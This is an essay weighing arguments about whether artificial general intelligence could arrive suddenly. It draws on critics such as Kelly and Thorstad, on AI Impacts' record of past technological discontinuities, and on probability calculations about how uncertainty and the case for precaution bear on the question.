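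In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that people who expect superhuman AI soon make five assumptions without evidence: that AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, that it will have general intelligence, that silicon can support human intelligence, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. Much of his case is about measurement. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

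One of the five points is weaker now. Kelly could find no evidence that AI's performance, as opposed to the resources spent on it, was growing exponentially. METR's measurements of task length now provide some, although task length isn't the same as intelligence.

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski drew a contrast with nuclear physics in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and if that energy caused enough further fusions, the reaction would sustain itself. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood.

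General intelligence, by contrast, can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, fluency with language or the ability to predict the future. Without a definition, nobody knows whether it can be increased indefinitely, or whether a mind much cleverer than ours would be crippled in some other way. Cegłowski compares the study of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The alchemists experimented diligently and were right that matter consists of tiny particles. But their instruments weren't precise enough for the discoveries they needed, and they put mercury at the centre of their system because it was the only metal liquid at room temperature.

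In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a much stronger claim than that AGI will arrive suddenly, because it requires a long period of accelerating growth. Thorstad calls it extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence for it. Such a claim needs very strong evidence, and it isn't enough to show that nothing rules it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a single software insight could produce superintelligence, but Thorstad considers this a bare possibility until someone gives a reason to think it likely.

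Thorstad also has positive reasons to expect progress to slow. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation as much as they like but not the rest, the whole will never run more than ten times as fast. These claims about how research and computers work support his conclusion better than any gap in our knowledge of intelligence does.

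### Unsupported claims and false ones

The fact that nobody has shown that general intelligence will arrive suddenly doesn't mean that it won't. Kelly grants that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero, because we know so little about intelligence. But he also predicts that AI will consist of hundreds of new kinds of mind, none of them general-purpose. Supporting that prediction would require as much knowledge about intelligence as supporting the one he rejects.

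Cegłowski's contrast with nuclear physics has a similar problem. The physicists used their understanding to rule out a runaway reaction, so if they had understood less, they would have had less reason to think the test was safe. Cegłowski also points out that physicists eventually learned to turn one element into another, and that two handfuls of a metal made this way can destroy a city. Likewise, an alchemist who dismissed the possibility of such a weapon because nobody understood matter would have been wrong.

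How much evidence a claim needs depends on its prior. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive suddenly as it is if AGI won't. Someone who gave a sudden arrival a 1% chance should raise that to about 9%, while someone who started at 10% should move to about 53%. So Thorstad is right to demand very strong evidence if the prior is very low, but the low prior also needs a justification, and ignorance about intelligence can't provide one.

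The burden of argument also depends on how strong the claim is. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish people who think that AI will inevitably transform society from people who think it likely, and argue that the first group's burden is formidable. Past predictions give some reason to distrust that kind of certainty. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal production and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population, now about eight billion, became infinite by 2026. These failures count against anyone who is sure that a leap is coming, but they don't refute the weak version of the existence argument, which claims only that a leap is possible.

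### The reply from unknown thresholds

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat our ignorance as a reason not to assume that a sudden arrival is far off. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold when they became able to communicate or to grasp abstract concepts, when several abilities became good enough to work together, or through something nobody has thought of. Since we don't know which, we can't tell how far an AI model is from a similar threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that crossing it might take an entirely new design and another decade of research, but they argue that nobody is entitled to say it must.

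*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another page of the supplement, compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in the dark and fog. As the page argues, a runner who can't see the edge shouldn't assume that it is far away. But the comparison takes for granted that there is a cliff, and not knowing where a threshold might be is no evidence that one exists.

It also isn't evidence that a threshold is near. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threshold lies within the next ten tenfold increases in computing power, and each increase is equally likely to contain it. The table shows how our estimates should change as developers make these increases without crossing a threshold.

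| Increases made without crossing a threshold | Chance that one lies ahead | Chance of crossing it at the next increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Uneventful progress makes it less likely that a threshold exists, but it also leaves fewer places where one could be. In this example the second effect is slightly stronger, so the next increase becomes a little more likely to cross a threshold. The result would be different if the threshold could also lie far beyond the tenth increase. Nobody knows the true range, but the example shows why a smooth record is only limited reassurance and why not knowing where a threshold lies doesn't mean it is close.

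The ignorance argument counts equally against confident claims that AGI will arrive gradually. If nobody knows which parts of intelligence are useful without the rest, nobody knows whether early versions of a new system will be useful. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) criticises this one-sidedness under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". People who expect a gradual arrival need I5, the premise that one should expect gradual change unless there are good grounds to expect sudden change. The best support for I5 comes from the history of technology.

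### How often past technologies have jumped

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions for discontinuities in technological progress. Some came from questions posted online, some from people hoping for a reward, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. It followed no formal procedure in choosing among them and deliberately tried to pick technologies that had jumped.

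AI Impacts eventually examined 38 trends in 21 areas. It found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, 39 of which were of at least a century. In most cases, though, the earlier trend was too short or too irregular for a departure from it to be very surprising. Only ten events caused a discontinuity of more than a century that was also a clear break from an established trend:

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of past progress |
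|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of short messages across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of short messages across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
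| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

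Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one of these large and clear jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that a trend had, on average, about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, or about 3% over thirty years. It also reports that about 14% of all the progress in the trends came from these jumps, because each one was so large. The yearly rate is the right one for estimating whether AI will jump next year. The 14% is more relevant to whether progress will reach AGI in a jump or in ordinary steps.

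Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to contain jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, the rate is 4 in 50, which he rounds to 10%. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study checked the overlap between the two lists and found that about three in seven had passed, so a third may be slightly too low. The commenter also noted that Sempere's categories ranged from broad ones like "robotics" to narrow ones like "condoms", and a broad category has more chances to contain a jump.

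The jumps also differed in how predictable they were. An unpowered missile can't cross an ocean unless it starts out extremely fast, so the first one to do so was bound to be much faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone who noticed rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted that jump. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, were a bigger surprise. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and a year later another did so above 90 kelvin. So a field can jump past a point that its experts thought was a limit.

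Other jumps happened because somebody spent heavily on something that few people needed. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Trends in features such as size had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, compared with 0.7 for other trends. AI developers care a great deal about general ability, so a jump caused by earlier neglect is less likely there.

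A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. So if AI jumped, its progress might not soon return to its old pace.

### Whether intelligence is an exception

The obvious objection to using this record is that a more capable AI, unlike a bridge or a ship, can help to build its successor. AI Impacts reviews this and several other reasons to expect AGI to be exceptional and finds none convincing, though it calls the question open.

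One reason is that a small technical improvement can bring an enormous benefit. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. If makers know this, they will spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of bullets may jump, but the value buyers get for their money won't, because the new gun will be far more expensive.

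This argument is good when people know what they will gain. It is much weaker if the threshold is unknown, because nobody will pay a hundred times as much to reach a speed that they don't know is special. Developers could then cross the threshold by accident while spending no more than they would on an ordinary improvement. In this respect, our ignorance about intelligence makes a jump somewhat more likely, because it weakens one reason to expect smooth progress.

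Competition with humans might also create a threshold, because an employer may have little use for an AI that is slightly worse than people at a job but may replace them all with one that is slightly better. AI Impacts answers that people differ in skill and that a machine will overtake them at different times in different tasks, so there are many small thresholds instead of one big one.

Neither of the two AI trends that the study examined showed anything exceptional. AlexNet, whose success at labelling images in 2012 persuaded many researchers to use neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, and chess had no jump of ten years or more. Grace says that two trends isn't very many. Sempere raised his estimate for AI from 10% to about 30%, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, but he admits he didn't do so in a principled way.

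### What an uncertain person should conclude

Someone who can't decide how intelligence works can still combine the possibilities. Suppose there are only two. Either AGI requires one more insight, in which case there is a 50% chance of a jump when someone finds it, or it requires many separate parts, in which case the chance is 5%. The numbers are invented for illustration. The overall probability is

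(credence in one insight × 50%) + (credence in many parts × 5%),

where credence means how likely one considers a hypothesis.

| Credence in one insight | Contribution of one insight | Contribution of many parts | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

(It is a coincidence that the second row gives the same 14% as Grace's figure.)

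Admitting that nobody really knows what intelligence consists of should move estimates of the chance of a sudden arrival towards the middle. Someone who was certain that many parts are missing should give some credence to the hypothesis that only one insight is missing, and so raise their estimate from 5%. Someone who was certain that only one insight is missing should lower theirs from 50% for the same reason. Neither has a reason to go to zero, which would require being certain of something stronger than either hypothesis.

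This doesn't tell an uncertain person what credence to give each hypothesis. A tempting rule is to treat them all equally, but then the answer depends on how one lists them:

| Hypotheses, with equal credence in each | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|
| One insight; many parts | 27.5% |
| One insight; many parts; only more computing power (5% chance of a jump) | 20% |
| An insight about learning; an insight about memory; an insight about planning; many parts | About 39% |

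The person in the third row knows no more about AI than the person in the first row. They have only split one hypothesis into three and given each part the weight the whole had before. So ignorance alone can't determine the credences, which have to come from evidence, such as the record of other technologies or the way AI methods have improved.

The 50% chance that finding the missing insight would cause a jump is also open to question. The transformer was an important insight, but researchers' charts showed it was only modestly better than rival designs at first. If the chance were 20%, equal credence in the first two hypotheses would give a 12.5% chance of a jump instead of 27.5%.

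### What to believe and what to prepare for

Whether to prepare for something depends on how much harm being unprepared would do as well as on how likely it is, which is why people often buy smoke alarms even though they think their house probably won't burn down. Suppose that preparing for a sudden AGI takes 1 unit of resources and would reduce the damage from one by 100 units. Preparing is then worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so it is worthwhile whether the right figure is 14% or 27.5%. If preparing takes 20 units, it is worthwhile only above 20%, so it is worthwhile at 27.5% but not at 14%.

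The core argument for precaution is that people should be ready for the worst case because nobody knows how fast AI will advance from human level to far beyond it. Yampolskiy (2021) makes this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism*, comparing slow progress to climate change, which raises temperatures by a few degrees in a century, and very fast progress to a rise of a hundred degrees in a week. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that their main argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on how quickly it arrives. But they add that if it could arrive quickly, people who wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may have little time left to act.

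The blogger Scott Alexander names the opposite mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen argued that all the possible futures of AI are "distant" and that society should take the plunge. Alexander objects to inferring "it will be fine" from "nobody can predict what will happen". He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he thought things would probably go well but still considered the danger serious.

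The main objection to precaution is that it could justify preparing for anything. Cegłowski complains that people who worry about AI multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. If a disaster would destroy 10¹⁵ units of value, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it gives an expected loss of 1,000 units, and it seems reckless not to give up 1 unit to prevent it. The same calculation would justify precautions against an imaginary threat, such as an angry wizard. It can also support opposite policies, because slowing AI might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of delaying a discovery that would have saved everyone.

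A sensible rule should therefore require some positive reason to take a possibility seriously, much as Thorstad does, and not just the fact that nobody can rule it out. The reason needn't be strong enough to make the event likely. A sudden arrival of AGI meets this standard, unlike the angry wizard, because humans are a partial precedent and even Sempere's stricter base rate is about 10%, far above one in a trillion.

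Kelly considers superhuman AI very unlikely but accepts that people should try to make AI friendly. He compares its arrival to an asteroid strike, a possibility that justifies paying some people to watch for asteroids but shouldn't determine how we plan cities. This is reasonable if the risk from AI is as small as the risk from asteroids. A risk of 10% or more would justify much greater spending.

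Ignorance also makes it hard to know what to prepare. Thorstad warns that safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for a later kind, just as methods for older, hand-written expert systems might do little for neural networks. If AGI is far away, it may be better to leave the work to people who will know more. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that "hard to predict" doesn't mean "impossible to prepare for". Some preparations don't require a theory of intelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak finds talk of machine "intelligence" unhelpful, but he shares the worry about technology whose behaviour people can't predict. He favours research on checking that a system stays within set limits, whether it is Windows 10 or an AI.

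Watching for early signs is another such preparation, because a smooth trend gives no warning to people who don't follow it. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* asks whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had been improving their ships for centuries, but the Aztecs saw only the result. Better monitoring would help with any arrival that gives some warning, so it is worth having whether one puts the chance of a jump at 5% or 50%. That estimate matters more for drastic measures that people would have to take before any warning, such as halting the development of more capable models.
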